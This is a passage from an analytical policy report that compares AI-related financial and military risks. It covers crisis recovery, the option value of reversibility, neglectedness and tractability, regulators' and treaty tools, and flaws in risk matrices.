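Exchanges can cancel trades, as US exchanges did with some of the most extreme ones after the 2010 flash crash. Governments can put new capital into a failed bank so that it can absorb its losses and keep lending. But the people who depend on the financial system can take much longer to recover than the system itself. If a sound building firm went bankrupt because the bank stopped lending for three months, the new capital doesn't bring back the firm.

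### How long incomes take to recover

The best evidence on that delay comes from *Recovery from Financial Crises*, in which Reinhart and Rogoff (2014) examined 100 systemic banking crises from 1857 to 2013. For each crisis, they counted the years from the peak in income per head until it reached that level again. They used income per head because a growing population can push total output past its old peak while the average person is still poorer.

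| Crises | Average fall in income | Mean years to recover | Median years | Share with a second downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 11.5% | 8.3 | 6.5 | 45% |
| 63 in advanced economies | 9.6% | 7.3 | 6 | 43% |
| 37 in emerging markets | 14.8% | 10 | 8 | 49% |

The means are higher than the medians because a few countries took decades to recover. A second downturn here means that income fell again before regaining its old peak, as happened in the United States after the panic of 1893. Of the twelve countries whose crises began in 2007 or 2008, only Germany and the United States had regained their old peaks by the time of the study.

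These figures probably overstate how much of the delay the banks caused. Spain took 26 years to recover from its 1931 crisis, but it also fought a civil war, and many of the other crises came with a currency crash or a government default. More recent crises may be shorter. An earlier column, *This Time Is Different, Again* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012), gives about four and a half years for systemic crises since the Second World War, compared with about ten years for 14 episodes in the Great Depression.

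However, regaining the old peak is a low standard for recovery. If income per head would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, a country that regains its peak after 6.5 years is still about 12 per cent below where it would have been. Average income can also recover even though some people never do. If five of every hundred equal earners never work again, average income returns to its previous level once the other 95 earn 5.3 per cent more.

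Financial harm is not reversible just because governments know how to rescue banks. At the median speed of recovery, a crisis that began in the first year of a five-year plan would still be holding incomes down when the plan ended.

### Irreversible events and irreversible paths

An irreversible event, such as a death or a nuclear detonation, happens on a particular day, and nobody can undo it. An irreversible path is a series of steps. People could have undone each step at the time, but together the steps become impractical to reverse.

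Suppose a bank hires an AI supplier to run its credit checks. In the first year, it could return to its old method within a month. By the fifth year, leaving the supplier is harder because the staff who knew the old method have left, the records are in the supplier's format, and two rival suppliers have closed. The bank became dependent gradually, without ever deciding to, so its supervisor had no obvious point at which to object.

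An arms race is harder to reverse because at least two governments have to act. A country that sends autonomous weapons to its border could quickly withdraw them at first. But once its rival has sent its own, and both have cut the units that the weapons replaced, neither can safely withdraw alone. They could agree to withdraw together, but each would want to check that the other had complied. That could be difficult, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval may differ from one that doesn't only in its software.

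Sunstein discusses Judge Richard Posner's argument that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions early because the gases accumulate. Even if emissions hold steady or decline, the concentration keeps rising, and slowing the warming later may be much harder and more expensive. Dependence on a supplier can build up in the same way, with no alarming change in any single year.

Some developments are less final than they look. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads they built during the Cold War, although it took decades. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop causing them from effects that somebody has to reverse. A false rumour about a bank may fade within weeks, but somebody has to act to end a bank's dependence on one supplier.

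### What waiting is worth

A government that expects to learn more soon has a reason to delay an irreversible choice, even one that looks good on current evidence. The economists Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, was a virgin redwood forest. Clearing the forest is effectively permanent, but authorities who preserve it can still sell the timber if they later learn that it is worth more than the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher concluded that decision-makers should mark down the expected benefits of an irreversible choice to account for the options it closes off.

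Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. As Rauchs and Willinger explain in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Henry showed that a rational person who expects better information before making later choices will take a more reversible position now. Their experiment on investment decisions strongly supported this prediction, though participants faced no pressure from shareholders or rival powers to act quickly.

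Suppose a government can use an AI system for two periods. The system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. It yields 10 per period if it is safe and loses 60 per period if it is unsafe. After the first period, the government learns whether the system is safe, even if it has not deployed it.

On average, deploying in the first period is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. If the government can withdraw the system, it keeps a safe one and drops an unsafe one, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the total is 12. If it can't, the second period is worth another 3 and the total is 6. Waiting is worth nothing in the first period and 9 in the second, because the government then deploys the system only if it is safe.

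| | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The government can withdraw the system | 12 | 9 |
| The government cannot withdraw it | 6 | 9 |

The government should deploy now if it can withdraw the system and wait if it can't, even though the irreversible deployment would make a profit on average. But if the chance that the system is unsafe were below about 7.7 per cent, the government should deploy now even if it couldn't withdraw the system. If the chance were above about 14.3 per cent, it should wait even if it could withdraw the system.

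This government's best result is 12 if it can withdraw and 9 if it can't, so it should pay up to 3 to keep the ability to withdraw, for instance by retaining the old software and the staff who can run it. Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy this kind of "option" to prevent it later.

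Withdrawing the system doesn't undo the harm it has already done. If the system is unsafe, the government still suffers the first loss of 60 and avoids only the second. Withdrawal is worth much more for targeting software, whose mistakes add up over many strikes, than for nuclear command and control, where the first failure could start a war.

Economists calculate the value of the missing information separately. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), Arrow's co-author compares a government that chooses after learning the truth with one that has to choose beforehand. If *B* is the benefit of running the system in the second period and E means the average over the possible outcomes, then:

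Option value = E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0) = 9 − 3 = 6

To get that 6, the government gives up the 3 it would have expected from the first period, so its net gain from waiting is 3. Economists who study company investment use "option value" for the gain from being able to postpone, which here is that net gain of 3. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they differ in this example. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) traces them to separate literatures.

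### When waiting teaches nothing

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting gains nothing if further work can't resolve the uncertainty. In the example, a government that would learn nothing in the first period gets 6 by deploying at once, even if it can never withdraw the system, and 3 by waiting.

Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the case for waiting can fail when people can learn only by committing themselves. A small trial may solve this problem if the government can reverse it. If a trial at a tenth of full scale revealed the truth, it would be worth 0.3 in the first period and 9 in the second. The total of 9.3 is slightly better than waiting and much better than an irreversible deployment.

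Trials reveal less about rare failures. Suppose a nuclear warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If engineers ran it for a year beside the old system, with nobody relying on it, they would have a 69 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms. The trial also wouldn't show how a frightened leader would respond to one. Trials of trading systems in calm markets have a milder form of the same weakness.

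Delaying AI in nuclear warning by a year may therefore do little good, although the possible harm is the least reversible of all. The size of the possible loss is a stronger argument for keeping AI out of launch decisions, and it supports refusing the system rather than postponing it.

### Is reversibility just severity again?

Severity already includes how long a harm lasts. If an analyst rates nuclear war as extremely severe because it would kill millions, then adds points because death is irreversible, she has counted the same deaths twice. Sunstein accepts that, on one reading, irreversibility is only "a kind of amplifier" of seriousness. Some irreversible harms, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are too minor to justify a special policy.

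This objection is right about the size of a harm, but it doesn't cover the timing of a decision. If the AI system that the government can't withdraw is unsafe, it loses 60 in each period of use, whether or not anybody finds out early. Deploying it now is worth 6. Waiting is worth 9 if the government will learn after one period whether the system is safe, and 3 if it won't, so the government should wait in the first case and deploy now in the second. The severity and probability of the harm are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why the best choice changes. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, missed this effect because they replaced uncertain future benefits with their average.

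An analyst can avoid double counting by recording a harm's permanence only once, under severity. Reversibility then affects how long to delay a decision and how much to spend on being able to reverse it.

Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility concerns losses that are different in kind. Returning a stolen £500 puts a bank customer back where she started, but $14.2 million can't do that for parents whose child has died, even if it is a sensible value to place on preventing a death in a road safety budget. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), he notes that a remedy may be inadequate, or that outsiders may never know whether it is adequate. But he doesn't claim that what is lost has infinite value. His argument supports reporting deaths separately from financial losses, but not ranking every risk of death above every financial risk.

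### When delay does lasting harm

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. An army that puts off better targeting software for a year may kill people it would otherwise have spared. In Sunstein's example, cutting fossil fuel use to slow climate change may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own, and the money spent on the cuts can't be recovered. A government that considers the irreversible harms of only one option can usually justify the choice it already preferred.

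The worked example accounts for the expected benefit lost in the first period by waiting, but it assumes that the government can still deploy the system later. If there is a chance *q* that the opportunity disappears, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 6 from an irreversible deployment when *q* is more than one third. Someone who argues that a rival will deploy first should therefore estimate how likely that is, and consider whether deploying now would make the rival hurry.

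Safeguards can also be hard to reverse. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a government should start with less investment if it may be unable to cut back later, and with more if it may be unable to expand. Dependence on a single AI supplier looks more like the second case. A rule that makes banks keep a second supplier is fairly easy to repeal if it proves wasteful, but if regulators wait until every bank uses the same company, there may be no second supplier left.

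## Where further effort would reduce the most risk

A rule requiring banks to keep a second AI supplier achieves little if no official has time to enforce it. A government that can hire twenty people therefore needs to know how much of each harm they could prevent, as well as how bad, how likely and how lasting the harm is. How much they could prevent depends on tractability, which is how much of the risk extra effort would remove, and on neglectedness, which is how little effort the risk receives now for its size.

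Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so each additional person tends to achieve less. For example, the first official to ask banks which AI supplier they use may learn something important, but the thousandth will mostly be checking other people's work.

### Three factors that multiply

80,000 Hours multiplies three factors to estimate the good that one extra person would do. Applied to risks, they are:

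| Factor | Definition as a ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale | Good done ÷ percentage of the risk removed |
| Tractability | Percentage of the risk removed ÷ percentage increase in effort |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person |

The percentage of the risk removed is the denominator of the scale ratio and the numerator of the tractability ratio, so it cancels. The percentage increase in effort cancels in the same way. This leaves the good done per extra person, which is the number a budget officer wants. The formula works equally well with dollars instead of people.

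The framework came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. In earlier versions, analysts scored tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) by choosing a verbal description. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to estimating the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1 per cent where it is slow.

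In this invented example, AI adds an expected loss of £10 billion a year through a financial risk and £20 billion a year through a military risk, with deaths converted into money at a stated rate. A thousand people work on the financial risk, and doubling their number would remove 10 per cent of it. Two hundred people work on the military risk, and doubling their number would remove 1 per cent of it.

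| | Financial risk | Military risk | Military ÷ financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by removing 1% of the risk | £100 million | £200 million | 2 |
| Increase in effort from one extra person | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Share of the risk removed by 1% more effort | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Good done per extra person | £1 million | £1 million | 1 |

The military risk is twice as large and five times as neglected as the other, but only a tenth as tractable, so the two rank equally (2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1). Someone who compared only their size, or only how few people work on them, would have confidently chosen the military one.

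### Diminishing returns

The table spreads the effect of a doubling evenly over everyone who joins. In practice, the early arrivals usually achieve more. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort removes the same share of the original risk:

Share removed = *t* × log₂(new effort ÷ old effort)

Here *t* is the share of a risk that one doubling removes, so it is 0.1 for the financial risk and 0.01 for the military one. The two risks then look equal only for a small team.

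| People added | Good done if all join finance | Good done if all join the military |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £28.6 million | £27.5 million |
| 200 | £263 million | £200 million |
| 1,000 | £1,000 million | £517 million |

Twenty more people would enlarge the finance field by 2 per cent but the military field by 10 per cent, so they would use up more of the best opportunities in the military field. This makes a trivial difference for a team of twenty but a nearly twofold difference for a programme of a thousand. A field's neglect is therefore a stronger reason for a small team to work in it than for a large one.

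A large group can also be split between the two domains. With 200 people to place, the most productive split sends about 167 to finance and 33 to the military, which keeps the two workforces in their original ratio of five to one. The total benefit is about £267 million, only slightly more than the £263 million from sending everyone to finance. When two risks are this close, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, and there is little to gain from a long argument about the perfect split.

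### How far to trust the result

Critics object that neglectedness isn't a separate factor. On a curve of total good done against total effort, neglectedness only shows how far along the field is, while the value of further effort depends on how steep the curve is at that point. An analyst who can measure the steepness directly doesn't need three factors. 80,000 Hours accepts that it is sensible to compare past projects directly where their costs and results are comparable. Health economists can often do this, but people who want to prevent an AI-assisted war have no such record, so they have to estimate the factors.

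Multiplying rough estimates also multiplies their errors. 80,000 Hours converts each factor to points, with two points for each factor of ten, and adds them up. In the example, the military risk gains 0.6 points for scale and 1.4 for neglectedness, then loses 2 for tractability. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less, about a thirtyfold difference, as a close call. It is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points, a hundredfold difference. An analyst who found military work ten times as productive as financial work should therefore still hesitate, because a tenfold difference is only two points.

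Errors also come from mixing definitions of who works on a risk. Suppose 200 specialists study AI in finance full time, and another 800 bank staff reduce the same risk as a by-product of other work. An analyst can count all 1,000 people and estimate that doubling them removes 10 per cent of the risk, or count only the specialists and estimate that doubling them removes 2 per cent. Both methods give a risk reduction worth £1 million per extra person. But if she combines the headcount of 200 with the 10 per cent reduction, she gets £5 million, and extra work on the financial risk looks five times as valuable as it is.

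Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it requires a judgement about work that nobody has done yet. The Delphi experts' lower figures under "pragmatic mitigations" measure how much risk a vague package of measures might remove, but not how much effort it would take. A better approach is to ask who has the power to act in each domain, and on which pathways.

### What financial regulators can already do

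Financial supervisors work outside the banks they inspect and can demand records, question managers and order changes. Most rich countries have employed them for decades. A new AI team could use these powers from its first week. But most of the supervisors' tools were designed for other dangers, so they cover some of the ways AI could cause harm better than others.

Stress tests come closest to measuring the risk that firms will all sell at once. In a conventional test, the supervisor specifies a fall in prices and the bank calculates whether it would survive. This works poorly for herding, because the size of the fall depends on what the firms' own systems do. A test designed for AI would give the same alarming news to the trading and risk systems of thirty firms and add up the orders they produced. If twenty-five of them tried to sell the same bonds, the supervisor would have found the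 weakness before a real sell-off.

In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, ran AI-specific market or cyber stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that an AI-specific market test would be valuable, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Such a test looks feasible because the firms to test, the legal powers and the experience of running tests already exist. The results would still need careful interpretation, since a firm may change its model the following month and people may override it in a real crisis.

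Exchanges can halt trading without knowing why prices are falling, so a halt can stop an AI-driven slide as well as any other, at least until trading systems learn to anticipate halts. The main limit is that halts only cover trading on an exchange, such as trading in shares or futures. Most corporate bonds change hands directly between dealers and investors, and a halt doesn't stop customers from moving their savings out of a bank.

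### Rules for critical suppliers

The UK has a financial tool that could start working quickly once the government decides to use it. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A year later, it had not designated any. In October 2025, during the parliamentary committee's inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud service took Lloyds Banking Group offline. Two large cloud providers told the committee that they expected to come under the rules, and Google said it was already prepared.

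The first designations took effect in July 2026. They covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, which brought the number of companies under oversight to nine.

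The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now oversee these companies jointly. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026) explains that the regulators can gather information from the companies and assess their resilience, and that the companies must manage risks to their critical services and report major incidents. The powers cover only the services that matter to the whole financial sector.

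BlackRock and Bloomberg matter for herding as well as for outages. BlackRock supplies other institutions with Aladdin, a platform for managing investments, and Danielsson and Uthemann name Bloomberg among the data vendors that could give many firms the same view of risk. But the new rules are about resilience, which mostly means keeping a service running. A platform that never fails could comply fully even if it led every client to sell on the same morning. Supervisors now have regular access to both companies, which know a great deal about which firms share which tools. To address herding, supervisors would also have to ask about correlated decisions, which would take a few skilled people and perhaps a wider mandate, but no new institution.

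Neither list includes a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services. The lists therefore do not cover a bank's dependence on a single such developer's model for its cyber defences. Designating these developers would not have prevented the disruption of June 2026, when a US export order cut European users off from two models, because a British regulator cannot overrule the US government.

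### What the Financial Stability Board found

The best evidence on current effort in finance is a survey that the Financial Stability Board ran in early 2025. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation, and covered most of the board's 24 member countries and jurisdictions. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes the authorities' monitoring as "still at an early stage".

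A large majority of the authorities collect data on how widely firms use AI, mostly through surveys that firms can usually decline to answer. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none does so more often. Only a few collect data on whether AI makes firms trade in the same direction, the information a supervisor would need about herding.

Definitions add to the problem, because some firms that buy and modify a model report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. Suppose ten banks buy the same credit model and each adjusts it slightly. If six report it as their own, the supervisor sees only four banks sharing a supplier, and the survey misses most of the shared dependence it was meant to reveal.

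Many AI suppliers also fall outside financial supervision, and the board's decisions are not binding. The authorities it interviewed prefer to keep rules that treat all technologies alike unless AI-specific ones become necessary. This approach works well for limiting excessive borrowing, whatever software the borrower uses, but less well for correlated models, where the danger comes from a feature of the technology.

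| Pathway in finance | Closest existing tool | What the tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sell together because their models are alike | Stress tests and surveys of AI use | How the models would react to the same news |
| Trading programs speed up a fall | Trading halts | Assets that trade away from exchanges |
| A shared supplier fails or suffers an attack | Oversight of critical suppliers | AI developers that nobody has designated |
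| The debt-financed AI boom collapses | Ordinary bank supervision | Funds and private lenders outside banking rules |

Financial regulators have limited power over cyber risk because they don't control when an AI company releases a model. In August 2026, the chair of the Financial Stability Board asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models as a priority. The board itself says only that it is looking at what steps it can take within its mandate (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

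### Who can act on military AI

Armed forces have no equivalent of an outside bank examiner. The ministry that buys a targeting system usually also tests it, uses it and investigates its mistakes. Legislatures and courts can intervene, but they often do so after the event and without seeing classified records.

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a language model to both banks and armies therefore still has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian version. An army might benefit from the testing this involves, but the Act's enforcers can't check how its officers use the model to choose targets.

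Existing humanitarian law covers AI. Armies have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whether or not software helped choose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that governments have not agreed on a dedicated set of prohibitions for autonomous weapons. The existing rules are most useful when an investigator can reconstruct the decision, and AI makes that harder if nobody recorded what the software recommended.

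### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one.

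About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

A formula that assumes steady progress is a poor fit for negotiations that require consensus. A register that covers half of a country's banks is already useful, but a treaty may never exist if only two of three reluctant governments accept it. Suppose each of the three has a 30 per cent chance of dropping its objection, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is 2.7 per cent. Even if a diplomatic team doubled one government's chance to 60 per cent, the overall chance would rise only to 5.4 per cent.

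The willing countries could negotiate a separate treaty, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto but leave out some of the armies most likely to use these weapons, at least at first. It could still affect what companies build and what allies are willing to share. The 1980 convention is also somewhat encouraging, because its members banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. But violations of a ban on these weapons may be harder to detect, because a blinding laser leaves recognisable injuries, while the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person approved the attack.

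Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only part of military AI. It would not cover a program that lists sixty buildings for an officer to approve as targets before evening, or a language model that advises a president, because neither is an autonomous weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says that diplomats long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons and have paid more attention to its other uses since 2023.

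### Nuclear promises and the Shenzhen understanding

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in nuclear command and control systems. The resolution "demands" that people keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not start decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

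The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions, according to its official record. Such resolutions don't bind governments, so their influence depends largely on who supports them. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against the resolution.

Some of those states had already promised much of what the resolution asks for. It cites a November 2024 statement by China and the United States that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a similar commitment by Britain and France. The United States, under a new administration, still voted no. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military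 Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded 167 votes for that resolution and 5 against, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joining the United States in opposition. The United States seems more willing to accept a limit on AI in nuclear decisions than international supervision of military AI.

That makes direct agreements between rivals look more promising. On 19 November 2026, presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep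 AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The written declaration that the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin during the same summit is about other matters, which *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it.

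Bessent's wording would permit most of the uses that worry critics. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each name would count as involved in the decision, and a strike on one house would not count as a major operation. The understanding could still be valuable if it lets officials on both sides work out details, such as an agreement that neither country will let software alone raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. A small team that understood both the software and the diplomacy could contribute a lot to such talks, if they happen.

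### Military work that needs no treaty

A defence ministry can set conditions on its own targeting software without asking any other country, so slow progress in Geneva doesn't mean that all military AI risks are hard to reduce. The ministry could require the software to keep the records that investigators would need after a strike such as the one on the school in Minab. Commanders could use the same records to check whether approval had become a formality.

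Such a rule would face resistance. Officers may fear that the records will end up in court, and a ministry at war may refuse anything that slows it down. But the rule needs the consent of one government instead of 128, and a few engineers with security clearances could design it. The military risk is therefore much more tractable for an official who can rewrite a procurement contract than for an outside funder who can only campaign for a treaty.

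Measures in finance also vary in difficulty. One regulator could run an AI stress test, while a worldwide standard for reporting shared models would need agreement among many. Overall, finance still seems easier for a new government team to make progress in than the military, because people who already have access can do more of the useful work and officials can see sooner whether it has succeeded. Finance could lose most of that advantage if a military team worked inside a cooperative ministry.

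### Measuring the effort that exists

To use the formula properly, an analyst needs comparable counts of staff or spending in both domains. The Financial Stability Board's survey covers how authorities monitor AI, which is only indirect evidence of how many people do the work. Votes and conferences are even weaker evidence for the military side, because hundreds of diplomats can attend a meeting even if nobody is testing targeting systems.

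The analyst doesn't need exact figures, because only the ratio between the domains affects the comparison. In the worked example, the military risk ranks higher only if fewer than a fifth as many people work on it as on the financial risk. A count that is off by 20 per cent in each domain would often be good enough. For a field that nobody has searched thoroughly, 80,000 Hours assumes spending of at least $1 million a year, since even obscure problems usually get some group's attention. This assumption is especially sensible for military AI, where much of the work is secret.

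The value of new work also depends on what others would do without it. Most of the authorities in the board's survey planned to collect more data on AI, with third-party suppliers and algorithmic trading among their priorities. If the Bank of England is about to build an AI stress test anyway, a new team that builds one first only brings the benefit forward by a year or so. The team might do more good by studying the suppliers that no authority plans to cover.

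### When nobody works on a risk for a good reason

If few people work on a risk because experienced people looked at it and found they could do nothing, that neglect is evidence of low tractability. An analyst who gives the risk a high neglectedness score, then an average tractability score because she knows little about it, has counted the neglect only as an advantage. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

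One bad reason for neglecting a risk is that the people in charge don't bear the harm. A bank has a strong reason to prevent its own losses but much less reason to prevent the losses its sales cause others. An army that uses a targeting program doesn't suffer when the program selects a clinic in another country as a target. Cheap safeguards may go untried because nobody with the power to adopt them would benefit much. Someone who gives the victims more weight than the current decision-makers do should expect to find unusually good opportunities to reduce risk.

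Secrecy can also limit what further effort achieves, because outsiders can't help with a nuclear warning system that the defence ministry won't let them see. But the ministry could decide to give them access, and it may itself be neglecting the problem.

A small trial can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a government thinks that doubling the effort on a neglected risk is equally likely to remove 10 per cent of it or none of it. The average reduction is 5 per cent, but the government doesn't have to commit the whole team on the basis of that average. It could send two of its twenty people to investigate for six months, which uses 5 per cent of the team's yearly work. The rest of the team can join them if they succeed, and little is lost if they get no access and find nothing to do.

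### When the money goes to the wrong part

A well-funded domain can still contain a neglected problem. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI risk in finance, and 980 of them deal with fraud, chatbots and unfair lending. Only 20 study herding, the risk that firms' models would sell at the same time, which accounts for £2 billion of the £10 billion expected loss. If doubling those 20 people would remove 5 per cent of the herding risk, each additional person would reduce the expected loss by about £5 million, five times the average for the whole domain.

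This kind of imbalance is plausible, because the board's survey found that many authorities ask firms how much AI they use, but few track whether AI makes firms trade alike. A funder who dismisses finance as crowded because it has thousands of regulators could miss some of the most productive work available.

The same calculation can favour the military. Suppose hasty approval of AI-generated targets accounts for £4 billion of the £20 billion military loss, ten people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 2 per cent of that £4 billion. Each additional person then prevents about £8 million of losses. Finance and the military are still equal as whole domains, at £1 million per person, but a government that compared only whole domains could assign its team to work that prevents a small fraction of the losses it could have prevented elsewhere.

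## Combining the criteria into a ranking

Suppose, for illustration, that over the next five years AI adds a 20 per cent chance of a financial crisis that costs $5 trillion and a 0.1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The crisis is 200 times as likely, but the war is much worse. To rank the two risks by any method, an analyst has to decide how far the war's greater severity makes up for its lower probability.

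### Four methods and their trade-offs

The *expected loss* method converts every harm into one unit. At $10 million per death, the war would do $1,000 trillion of harm, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that comes to $1 trillion. A 20 per cent chance of losing $5 trillion also comes to $1 trillion, so the two risks tie. This method assumes that a disaster ten times as bad but a tenth as likely is equally important, however large the disaster. It also needs a price for a death (the value of a statistical life), but a minister who disagrees with the price can see and change it.

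Probability and outcome may still not be enough to rank risks, because people differ in how strongly they want to avoid the same outcome. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes two decision-makers with the same forecast of earthquake costs. The one who would accept a cost of 20 units faces a significant risk, while the one who would accept 28 does not.

With *weighted scores*, the analyst rates each risk from 1 to 5 on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the crisis gets 3 for severity, 4 for probability and 4 for tractability, and the war gets 5, 1 and 2. If all three criteria count equally, the crisis ranks higher, by 11 points to 8. If severity gets 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each, the war ranks higher, by 3.6 to 3.4. The war moves ahead once severity has more than about 56 per cent of the weight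 and the other two criteria share the rest equally. No research on AI can establish what the weight should be.

Wall describes a US Army grid that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, with no reason given for the weights. The grid gives both an "almost never" catastrophe and a "highly likely" marginal event a score of 2.8. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such ratings only show order. A 4 is more than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much, so sums and products of ratings have no clear meaning. 80,000 Hours' points avoid this problem because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

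A *catastrophe-first* rule ranks every risk that could kill more than, say, 10 million people above every risk that could not. Under this rule, no amount of ordinary loss can outweigh a catastrophe. Taken literally, it would rank the war above the crisis even if the war had a one in a billion chance of happening and the crisis were certain.

A workable version therefore needs a minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.1 per cent, the war just qualifies, but it would lose its special status if its probability fell to 0.09 per cent, even though the danger had barely changed. A government can soften this effect by reserving part of its budget for catastrophes and ranking everything else by expected loss.

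In *structured deliberation*, the members of a group study the same information about each risk, discuss it and agree on an order. They don't have to express their trade-offs as numbers, which helps with harms that are hard to price, such as a cancelled election. However, another group could reasonably choose a different order.

### How a risk grid can get the order wrong

Many official risk registers use a grid, or risk matrix, with bands of likelihood as rows and bands of impact as columns. Each cell has a colour, usually from green for low priority to red for high. Grids are appealing largely because they are quick to read and don't require exact estimates.

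Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. If more severe risks tend to be less likely, a matrix can do worse than a random choice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example of this, in which likelihood and severity always add up to the same number.

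Suppose that number is 0.75, both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The grid rates a risk medium if either its likelihood or severity is high, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |

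Risk C is four times as large as A but gets a lower rating. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, because the products of the medium risks are all below 0.125 and those of the low risks are all above it. A minister who always dealt with medium risks before low ones would therefore address the smaller risk first every time, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

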